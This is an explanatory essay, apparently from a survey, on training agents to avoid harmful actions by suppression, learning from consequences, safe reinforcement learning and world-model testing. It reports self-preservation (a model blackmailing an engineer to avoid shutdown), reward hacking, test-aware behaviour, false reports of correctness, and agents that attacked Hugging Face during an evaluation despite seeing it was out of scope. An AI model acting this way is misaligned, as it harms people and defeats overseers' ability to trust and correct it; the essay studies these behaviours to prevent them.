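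Real networks share weights between outputs, so a penalty on one command usually affects others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives a formula for this. After a small training step on situation x, the change in the log-probabilities in another situation x′ is approximately

Δ log π(·|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′,x) · G(x,y).

G is the push that the loss gives each output's score in the training example, and η is the size of the step. K measures how far that push carries over to the scores in x′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Whether penalising one deletion command discourages another depends mainly on K, and nothing in the loss favours generalising by what a command does. If the network already represents both commands as ways of losing the dataset, the penalty may well discourage both. If it represents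 them by their spelling, the penalty could instead discourage a harmless command that looks similar.

### Where the probability goes

In the table, the other deletion command gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves, in a simplified setting, that when training penalises one output, the most likely of the others becomes even more likely. The effect can arise wherever training makes outputs less likely, including in DPO, GRPO and methods for making a model forget something.

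*SPS* (2026) describes the same problem in reward training, where penalising an output that was already unlikely can make the most likely output even more likely. For example, suppose the disk-space agent deletes the dataset 90 per cent of the time, clears the cache 8 per cent of the time and compresses old logs 2 per cent of the time. Compressing the logs frees too little space, so it is penalised. Under the same rule as before, one penalty of size 1 raises the chance of deletion to 96 per cent and cuts the chance of clearing the cache, which was not penalised, to 4 per cent.

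DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. Its loss depends on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, and this can rise while both become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises several analyses that found this effect. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which answers gain the lost probability. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

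They explain this geometrically. The comparison pushes the network's internal state along the difference between the two words' directions, which leaves out much of what the words have in common. Moving from "Never" towards "No" means becoming less negative, and "Yes" may lie further along the same line.

The same thing can happen in safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The cause was pairs of answers that the model represented too similarly. To find them, the researchers add up the network's hidden states over each answer's tokens, giving H⁺ and H⁻, and calculate

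H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

A higher score means the answers are more similar. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding an imitation loss on the preferred answers. Similarity measures based on tokens did not reliably identify the harmful pairs, so a developer couldn't find them just by looking for commands with similar spelling.

### What changes inside the network

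Suppression training could erase a model's ability to produce an output, or leave that ability in place but inactive. To examine this, Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on 24,576 pairs of abusive and harmless continuations. The training reduced the model's average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

Each neuron in the layers that Lee and colleagues studied adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state when it is active, and some of these lists make abusive words more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) left the lists almost unchanged, and every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the internal state, which made the neurons that promote abusive words less active.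 Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce abuse without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that quieter toxic neurons do not fully explain DPO's effect. They set selected neurons in each original model to the activity levels they had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the full explanation, changing the toxic neurons alone would reduce toxicity as much as DPO did.

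| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Changing the 256 most toxic neurons | Changing four large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others towards it, leaving a net reduction. The four groups in the last column contain the neurons that moved away, which is why changing only those neurons can reduce toxicity more than DPO does.

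Yang and colleagues still agree with Lee and colleagues' broader conclusion, and describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked". They also imitated DPO without training. In Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting the activity of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each gave a toxicity score of 0.241, the same as DPO, though with some loss of language quality. A change that small is unlikely to contain much new knowledge about what abuse does to people.

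*MetaSteer* (2026) goes further and treats DPO as adding roughly one fixed direction to the model's internal state. A fixed shift cannot represent arbitrary context-dependent behaviour, which would be a serious limit for a rule such as "delete the dataset only if a backup exists". However, this result is derived rather than measured. The derivation is exact only at the token where the preferred and rejected answers first differ, and different pairs need not share a direction.

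Similar evidence exists for other kinds of fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small models to count letters. In one test, a model that could count a's had to learn to count b's. Every training string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. When the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model could count a's again, so fine-tuning had put a thin "wrapper" around the old ability. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation more.

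The researchers also trained story-writing models to stop using plot twists. One version of this training reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, the same as for a model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of further training on stories with twists, the model that had been trained to stop using them included twists in 56 per cent of its stories, compared with 31 per cent for the other model. The suppression training had evidently left something in place that made twists easier to relearn.

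In these counting models the changes were concentrated in a few neurons, whereas Lee and colleagues found changes spread across the network. They suspect that the penalty for drifting causes the spread, because it discourages large changes anywhere. According to all of these studies, a model can stop producing something without losing the ability to produce it. But the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the tasks involved abuse, counting and stories. It is reasonable to expect that a model trained to avoid a destructive command could still say what the command would do, but none of the researchers tested this directly by asking a model before and after such training.

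### Learning from text that training penalises

Suppression can also add knowledge. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that models trained with wrong answers as negative examples became much better at telling correct answers from plausible wrong ones. They learned the most from near misses, but these may also be similar enough to the correct answers to cause the displacement that Razin and colleagues found.

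Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could learn content that it had seen only in penalised text. He used Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, and 2,560 random passwords. Each password was 16 tokens long, drawn from a set of 26. The experiment had three stages:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
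2. DPO trained it to prefer fresh random passwords to the 2,560 listed ones, which it saw 60 times each. To avoid the listed passwords, the model had to memorise something about them.
3. The model learned to write 95 per cent of the listed passwords after the word "reverse", while the DPO training continued.

The remaining 128 passwords had appeared only as rejected examples. After "reverse", the model still gave their tokens a probability 13 per cent higher than chance, or about 4.3 per cent instead of 3.8. Over 16 tokens, this makes a typical password about seven times as likely as chance, but still far too unlikely to guess in practice. The effect appeared in all eight runs.

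Roger had to arrange the training carefully to get this result. He froze the second half of the network during the second stage, so that the model would store the passwords where other prompts could make use of them. Only some models showed the effect, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the list. The figure also comes from the point in the third stage when the effect was strongest. (Picking the best moment doesn't explain the result, since the same measure stayed slightly below chance for new random passwords.)

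The experiment shows that penalising text can teach a model its content while making the model less likely to express it, and that other training can later lead the model to do so. Roger worries about an agent that exploits a bug in its developers' code. If the developers penalise the transcript, the agent may memorise the bug to avoid it, then exploit it in another context.

A rejected transcript could also contain information about consequences. If the disk-space agent wrote "this is the only copy" before deleting the dataset, a penalty on the transcript might help it memorise that fact. If the terminal printed those words instead, the usual loss mask would exclude them from training. And passwords are arbitrary strings, so memorising them is much easier than learning what a command causes.

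### The case for suppression

Suppression training with DPO takes few resources because it needs no reward model and doesn't have to generate new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler and more stable than RLHF. DPO can save even more work when training terminal agents, because a developer can write a pair of commands without building a server to run them on. But it can also produce smaller gains than other methods, as it did when compared with Early Experience.

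A stronger argument for suppression training is that some actions are too dangerous to try. To learn their consequences safely, an agent needs either a record of them, a simulation, or a disposable copy of the environment. A server is easy to copy, but a power grid or a customer's trust is not. A developer who knows that a command is dangerous can discourage it immediately, before the agent understands why. However, the developer has to think of the command first, and a penalty that ignores context may also discourage the command when it would be safe, as on the 30 servers in 100 where the dataset has a backup.

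The knowledge that suppression leaves in place can also be useful. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so it can correct them, but not to make them itself. Likewise, an agent that had forgotten what a deletion command does couldn't warn a user about to run it, or recognise a script with the same effect.

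## Suppression and learning from consequences compared

To stop the disk-space agent from destroying recordings, a developer can penalise the deletion command or train the agent on what the command does. The two methods make different demands:

| Question | Suppression training | Learning from consequences |
|---|---|---|
| What signal does it need? | A label marking an action as bad, or a better action to prefer | A record of what followed the action |
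| What carries over to new situations? | Avoidance of actions that the network represents as similar | Knowledge of how the environment responds, if it still works the same way |
| What does it cost? | Labelled examples and a training run | An environment to act in and a way to record the effects |
| What harm must occur in training? | None | Some, unless it happens in a copy, a simulation or an old record |

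Neither kind of learning transfers perfectly to new situations. A penalty on one deletion command can leave another command with the same effect almost as likely as before. Knowledge of an action's effects fails in an environment that works differently from the one used in training. SPA's training on Sokoban, for example, didn't help with FrozenLake, and an agent that learned how deletion works on ordinary disks could be wrong about a storage service that keeps old versions of every file.

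It is hard to say which method prevents more harm, because none of these studies compares the two directly on the same harm. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO improved agents less than Early Experience did, but they tested both in simulated shopping and household tasks, where nothing of value could be lost. The studies of DPO and abusive language measured a harm but didn't train any model on the effects of abuse. RLHS measured losses to customers, but both of its chatbots learned from preferences and differed only in when the ratings were given. A direct test would train one copy of an agent on penalties and another on recorded effects, then count how often each destroys data with commands that appeared in neither copy's training. Both copies would need the same incentive to protect the data, because an agent that predicts a loss but has no reason to avoid it might still run the command.

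### Good actions and good reasons

Anthropic has also tested whether a model learns more from examples of good behaviour or from the reasons for it. The company had already found that models from many developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96 per cent of runs.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, almost all of its alignment training used ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it didn't carry over to scenarios in which the model read emails and acted on its own. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model,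 in which the rate of bad behaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off.

The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

The researchers first tried to fix the problem by generating dilemmas similar to the test scenarios, keeping about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and training Sonnet 4 to imitate them. In another version, they gave the model extra instructions for writing its answers, such as to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training. In the resulting answers, the model took the same good actions but was more likely to discuss its values and ethics.

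In a third dataset, the user rather than the model faced a dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour |
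|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with more reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on good actions alone removed about a third of the bad behaviour, and training on good actions with reasons removed more than four-fifths. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from dilemmas like those in the tests, even though the model never had to act in those conversations.

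Most of the difference came from the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent. The researchers conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This is plausible, but the extra instructions and the rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

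Training on dilemmas like those in the tests also made the tests less informative. It lowered the measured rate of bad behaviour but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of the broader assessment.

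Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This model started from a different stage of training, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reward training. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to some of the chats used in reward training, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster, even though it never needed the tools.

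Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. They say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

### Reasons without interaction

This is a third approach, distinct from suppression and learning from consequences. The model learns from text about what it should do and why, rather than from the environment's response to its actions, so it never sends a threat and sees what happens to the engineer.

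The method probably changed how much weight the model gave to harm more than it improved the model's forecasts. In an example from before the training, the model already writes that its plan could count as blackmail, then goes ahead because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. In an example from after the training, it notes that the threat could destroy the engineer's marriage and rejects the plan as a violation of his privacy and of a legitimate company decision. These are only examples the researchers chose to show, but in both the model understands what the threat would do.

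Written reasons are less useful when the model doesn't know the facts. In Early Experience, for example, training on explanations written without seeing the outcomes of other actions made the agent perform worse. A model can learn a lot about blackmail from pretraining text, but the disk-space agent can't learn from a book whether a particular folder has a backup. It could learn from text to look for one, and why that matters.

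### Learning about harm without causing it

An agent can learn about a harmful action by trying it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage, such as a disposable copy of the server. However, the agent can learn only about what the sandbox contains. A copy of the server has no analysts who need the recordings a week later, so the agent would learn that the files disappear but not that losing them harms anyone.

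Simulated outcomes can include such people, as RLHS's simulated purchases do. They are also useful for robots, where a collision can break something.

*Safe reinforcement learning* adds a limit on harm to the usual goal of maximising reward. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the agent must

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

E is the average over the agent's runs, γ discounts later steps, and d is the largest average cost the developer will accept. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which applies the same idea to chatbots. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold.

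*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this method to robot arms that follow written instructions and see through a camera. The robot's policy practises inside a world model that generates video of what each sequence of movements would lead to. One network scores the imagined frames for progress on the task, while another predicts the chance that the arm will touch an obstacle. For each task, the policy tries 16 imagined runs. The algorithm calculates GRPO advantages for reward and cost separately, then combines them:

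A = A_reward − η · A_cost.

The multiplier η sets how heavily training penalizes harm. After each group of runs, the algorithm adds 0.05 × (average cost − d) to η, but keeps η at or above zero. If the policy's average cost exceeds the limit d, η rises and training penalizes harm more heavily.

The earlier group of eight disk-space rollouts shows how this would work. Six passed the check, including two that deleted the dataset, and two freed too little space. Suppose that deleting the dataset costs 1 and everything else costs nothing:

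| Rollout | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared the cache or deleted the build folder | +0.58 | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| Deleted the dataset | +0.58 | −1.15 | −2.89 |
| Freed too little space | −1.73 | −1.15 | −0.58 |

Training discourages deleting the dataset only when η is above one third. With a limit of d = 0.2 and an average cost of 0.25, η would rise by 0.0025 per group. Starting from zero, with the average cost unchanged, η would take 134 groups to pass one third. The agent would delete 268 datasets in that time, which is a good reason to train in a simulator.

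*SafeDojo* used 1,500 simulated runs for each set of four tasks, half of them with collisions, to train its world model and the networks that score the runs. For the real robot, it used 50 demonstrations per task, none with a collision. It was compared with six other methods, including one that also limits penalties for unsafe actions but has no world model. When obstacles stood close to the target object, *SafeDojo*'s rate of collision-free success was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best other method. When the obstacles stood further away in the arm's path, an arrangement it hadn't trained on, it did only about as well as the best method without a world model. On a real robot arm, it had the highest average rate of collision-free success across five tasks.

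The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a limit on average cost cannot guarantee that an individual action is safe. With d = 0.2 in the disk-space example, an agent could destroy the dataset in one run out of five and stay within its limit. The survey also notes that sampling errors can lead an agent to exceed the limit. For instance, if a command rarely loses data, a group of 16 runs will probably include no loss, and the algorithm will treat the command as harmless.

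### When the simulator is wrong

The simulator can also be wrong about what an action causes. The world model in *SafeDojo* predicts eight movements at a time, then continues from that prediction, so small errors can accumulate. If each prediction had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, a simulation of 20 predictions would be free of serious errors only 67 per cent of the time. To make the model less sensitive to its own errors, the researchers sometimes froze the video it received during training.

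Reward training can make such errors more serious. If the simulator misses the harm in one way of completing a task, that way will look successful and safe, and training will favour it. Raising η wouldn't help, because there would be no predicted harm to penalise. Developers therefore need to check the simulator against real outcomes, particularly for the actions that training makes more common.

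### Interaction also teaches loopholes

The main objection to learning by interaction is that the agent also learns which loopholes earn reward. The grader is part of the environment, so an agent can learn how its actions affect the grader as well as the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents identical tasks and found strong evidence that agents trained with rewards exploit such loopholes substantially more often than agents without that training.

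GRPO can make this worse because it scores each run relative to the others in its group. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that on a hard task, a run that fools the grader is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. In a group of 16, its advantage would be +3.87. Some language-model graders will accept a single opening bracket as a correct answer. But a flaw in the grader matters only if the model being trained happens to find it, and one grader that failed many tests of this kind was not exploited when it was used in training.

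Developers can close the loopholes they find. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents earned rewards by finding the finished solution in a project's history or in another copy of the code. The researchers removed these copies and protected the tests from changes. However, models trained on rewards can then find other loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that models searching for loopholes in regulations kept adapting after each one was closed. The best model trained on historical rules also beat models trained on invented rules at finding loopholes in those invented rules, by over 15 percentage points.

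IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained models in four environments with deliberate flaws:

| Task | What the models learned |
|---|---|
| Respond to harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles | To behave safely when the style suggested a test, and unsafely otherwise |
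| Answer questions and report whether the answers are correct | To claim that they were correct regardless, when audits were rare |
| Summarise a text, with a reward for matching words | To match words at the expense of a useful summary |
| Submit code in a file that includes a score | To change the score instead of solving the task |

According to IBM Research, these exploits emerged without any instruction to cheat, often while the models also improved at the real task. Learning one exploit could help a model use or discover others. Models trained on the outputs of a cheating model also cheated more. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large these effects were.

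IBM's article argues that flaws in the environment can cause misbehaviour even when the reward is correct. This best fits the writing-style experiment, where the models relied on a misleading clue. In the summary task, the reward itself measured the wrong thing. Either way, a model that raises its score by editing a file has correctly learned what the edit does, so more accurate predictions would not make it less likely to edit the file.

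Feedback can have a similar effect without more training. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used error messages to recover from failures, but took more unsafe actions the more errors they tried to get around. These models are old, but the problem is still relevant because an error may be meant to stop the agent.

Prediction training could help an agent discover a loophole, though it doesn't by itself reward the agent for exploiting one. If a terminal agent can already predict that changing a test file will turn a failure into a pass, reward training only has to teach it that passing earns reward. Suppression can discourage that edit once developers know about it, but they may not think of every other way to alter the result.

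### Foreseeing harm and going ahead

A model can recognise a problem and carry on anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. METR, which tests AI systems, read the agents' recorded reasoning with the help of other models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports strong evidence, from samples of 10 to 30 runs, that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

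Foresight did sometimes restrain the agents. One agent realised it could delete or restart machines that Hugging Face was using. It wrote that doing so posed huge ethical risks and held back, but it continued with other parts of the attack. Another declined to take part. METR concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. It found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

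Other agents predicted the consequences of their actions and accepted them. Some ran experiments that could permanently ruin their own chance of completing the task, after weighing that loss against the value of the information to other agents. They could take an irreversible loss into account, but the benefit they considered was progress towards cheating the evaluation.

Most of the quoted reasoning shows only that an agent knew an action broke the rules, not that it predicted the damage the action would do. METR also says the models that helped it analyse the records were often unreliable, and an agent's written reasoning may not be what determined its choice. Still, the records make it hard to blame the attack on ignorance alone.

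In the earlier formula, these agents would have a reasonably accurate P̂ but a U that gave harm too little weight, so better predictions would not fix the problem. Pan gives an example of changing the weight instead. In a text adventure, an agent recognised that killing a character would earn it points, but chose not to do it because its prompt told it to behave ethically. Reward-maximising agents in the same set of games behaved less morally than agents that acted at random. So foresight helps an agent avoid harm only if its objective gives harm some weight, whether that weight comes from a prompt, a penalty in training or reasons it has learned from text.

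### Using both

A prohibition works better if the agent can recognise the effect it is meant to prevent. Suppose developers penalise the loss of recordings instead of a particular deletion command. If the agent can predict the loss, the penalty covers every command that would cause it, including a script the developers have never seen. The agent can still delete recordings that have a backup.

Training an agent to predict effects might also help ordinary suppression carry over between commands with the same effect. If two differently spelled commands both remove the dataset, learning to predict this can lead the network to represent them similarly, so penalizing either one might reduce the use of both. This is plausible, but the experiments with ECHO and PaW didn't test it.

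For a terminal agent, developers could combine the methods in stages. They would first run destructive commands on disposable servers and train the agent to predict the changes to the disk. They could then add training text explaining why some losses matter and when to ask a person. During reward training, they would lower the reward when the agent destroys data and fix the loopholes it finds. They could still penalise a few commands directly, because the agent's predictions will sometimes be wrong.

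Researchers have tested parts of this combination. *SafeDojo* combines a world model with a penalty for collisions. Anthropic uses documents, examples of good reasoning and varied training environments, and reports that each improves behaviour. Neither approach removes the need for a check at the moment of action. *Physical AI* recommends keeping such a check because a policy trained with a cost limit can still propose something unsafe. On the server, a simple program could block the deletion of any dataset until it had found and opened a backup, whatever the agent predicted.

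## Testing whether a model can predict the effects of its actions

After training an agent on the effects of its commands, a developer needs to test how much it learned. In the basic test, the developer puts a copy of the environment into a known state, picks an action, gives the model the information an agent would have at that point, and asks what will happen. The developer then runs the action and compares the result with the prediction. For the disk-space agent, the developer might pick the command that deletes the dataset, ask which files will be missing afterwards, and run the command on a disposable server.

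A test should compare the model's prediction with the state of the environment wherever possible, because the software's reply can omit an effect or be false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the software replies that it has written data as requested, although it has no code that does this. A model that correctly predicted no change would fail a test based on that reply.

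### Scoring a prediction

Shrivastava and colleagues tested ECHO's agents using cross-entropy, which averages over every token, so routine text can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and only one of them shows that a file is gone. Model A gives each routine token a probability of 0.99 and the important token 0.05. Model B gives each routine token 0.95 and the important token 0.90. The geometric mean probability is 0.96 for model A and 0.95 for model B, so model A gets the better score even though it failed to predict the deletion.

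Exact match counts a prediction as correct only if it is identical to the real reply, which can be too strict. The model trained in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* leaves out the numbers that ALFWorld attaches to household objects, so it would fail an exact match even when it named the right objects. Exact match can also be too lenient. If a command deletes files and prints nothing, a model that predicts an empty reply is counted as correct whether or not it could identify the deleted files.

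The tester can instead list the facts that matter and check each one. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the results of machine-learning programs, has its model predict the terminal output and state the type of error in a separate field. But this kind of check misses errors about any fact the tester didn't list. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the example of a database change that does what the user asked but silently removes a rule that other services depend on. If the tester lists only the requested changes, a prediction that misses the removal will count as correct. Free text also needs a grader, which can make mistakes. AgentWorldBench, the test in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, rates predicted replies on five dimensions by comparing them with real ones.

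Most facts don't change when an agent acts. If a command removes one of 100 folders, a model that predicts no change is right about 99 of them. Testers therefore often use *precision*, the share of predicted changes that really happen, and *recall*, the share of real changes that the model predicted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a change breaks five programs, and the model predicts that four will break but is right about only three. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. The model that always predicts no change has a recall of 0. When the effects are harmful, recall is worth checking separately, because missing one usually does more harm than a false alarm.

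### Choosing the cases

An agent's ordinary runs mostly contain familiar commands that work, and a model can predict those without knowing much about the rest. A sound test adds cases that rule out such shortcuts:

| Case | Disk-space example | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| An action the model wouldn't choose | Deleting the operating system's own files | Learning only about familiar commands |
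| Two actions that differ in one detail | Deleting a shortcut to the dataset, or the dataset itself | Recognising only the general type of command |
| A rare or irreversible effect | Deleting the only copy of the recordings | Always predicting that nothing will go wrong |
| An invalid action | Deleting a folder that doesn't exist | Assuming that every command works |
| An environment absent from training | A storage service that keeps old versions of files | Memorising how one system responds |

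*Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to include actions that a model wouldn't choose. In each situation, a model proposes the code change it prefers, a plausible alternative, a risky change, a subtly wrong one and a repair. Software then runs each change from the same restored state, so differences in the results come from the changes. Su and colleagues use records of these runs for training, but the same design works for a test.

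Similar actions can have very different effects. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about MongoDB, a database in which a field can hold the value "null" or be missing. A search for values greater than null finds nothing, but a search for values greater than *or equal to* null finds every record in which the field is null or missing. If an agent used these conditions to delete records, the first would delete nothing and the second would delete all of those records. A model that predicts the same result for both conditions gets one right, so the tester should give credit only if both predictions are correct.

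The same problem arises in robotics. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) points out that a model can predict the effects of one movement accurately but still be wrong about the effects of nearby movements. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) similarly criticize the usual ways of evaluating such models, which measure the clarity of predicted images or success on tasks. They propose changing an action slightly and checking how the prediction changes.

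Testers should score predictions of rare effects separately. If one command in 1,000 destroys data, a model that always predicts "no loss" is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The test should therefore include many destructive commands, along with harmless ones that look similar, so that a model that always predicts loss also scores badly. It also needs enough cases, because a model that correctly predicts 30 losses out of 30 could still miss almost 10 per cent of such losses in general (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 correct predictions in a row.

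### Predicting many steps ahead

A model that plans a long task has to predict the results of a series of actions. If each prediction is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that n predictions are all right is pⁿ. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time at each step would predict all 50 steps of a task correctly only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To predict every step correctly in 90 per cent of such tasks, it would need to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time at each step.

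Real errors are seldom independent, so accuracy per step is a poor guide to how often a model gets a whole run right. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every 50-step run is right on 98 per cent of steps but never gets a whole run right. A model that gets every step wrong in one run out of 50, and makes no mistakes in the others, has the same accuracy per step but gets 98 per cent of runs right.

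The test is also easier if the model sees the real reply after each action, because the reply corrects any earlier mistake. In a harder version, the model continues from its own predictions. If it wrongly predicts at step 3 that a folder still exists, it may predict at step 20 that a program will read a file from that folder. To find out whether an agent can plan ahead, a developer needs the harder version.

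### Simulating whole tasks in text

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the household results that The Decoder reported, tested both single steps and whole tasks. It covers five environments: the ALFWorld household, the ScienceWorld laboratory, the WebShop store, the TextWorld text adventures, and StableToolBench, in which a model calls a software tool once and receives an open-ended reply.

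The researchers recorded GPT-4o in the first four environments, with 40,000 runs each for the household, laboratory and adventures and 70,000 for the shop. They kept the failed runs as well as the successful ones. For StableToolBench they used 160,000 existing examples. They then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict each reply and whether the agent had completed the task. These are the percentages of predictions that matched exactly:

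| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Part of the improvement from training probably comes from learning the wording of each environment's replies. GPT-5's score in TextWorld rose from 9 to 44 per cent when it was given just three examples, and these can't have taught it much about how the games work. Li and colleagues accept that exact match underestimates accuracy in TextWorld, because several descriptions can fit the same state. In StableToolBench they also measured word overlap, which reached 79 per cent after training.

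Another reason for the near-perfect scores in the household and laboratory is that Li and colleagues gave the models a full description of the starting state, which can include the contents of closed drawers. A terminal agent has no such description of the server it is working on.

To test long runs, the researchers had an agent carry out a task inside the trained model's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. For the 7-billion-parameter simulator, the average ratio across seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. Searches were the main difficulty in WebShop, because the simulator had to invent the results. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for the GPT-4o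 agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

These ratios measure accuracy less well than they seem to. GPT-4o-mini has a perfect ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld because it succeeded at the same share of tasks both ways, but that share was only 7.7 per cent. The ratio also depends only on whether the agent completed its task. A simulator that wrongly predicted that the recordings would survive could still get a ratio of 1, because the replayed actions would free the same amount of space.

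In the environments with clear rules (the household, laboratory and adventures), accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded runs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones. In WebShop, accuracy kept improving up to about 70,000 runs, and in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000. Larger models also did clearly better in these two. Terminals probably behave more like StableToolBench than like the household, so predicting their output well may take a lot of data and a large model.

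The variety of recorded actions also mattered. In ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues compared training a simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with training it on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, from 0.49 to 0.81, evidently because the simulator trained on one competent agent had learned less about the actions that a weaker agent takes. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

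### Different routes to the same state

A model can get nearly every next step right and still track the state poorly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking any discs, names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because a column is almost never full.

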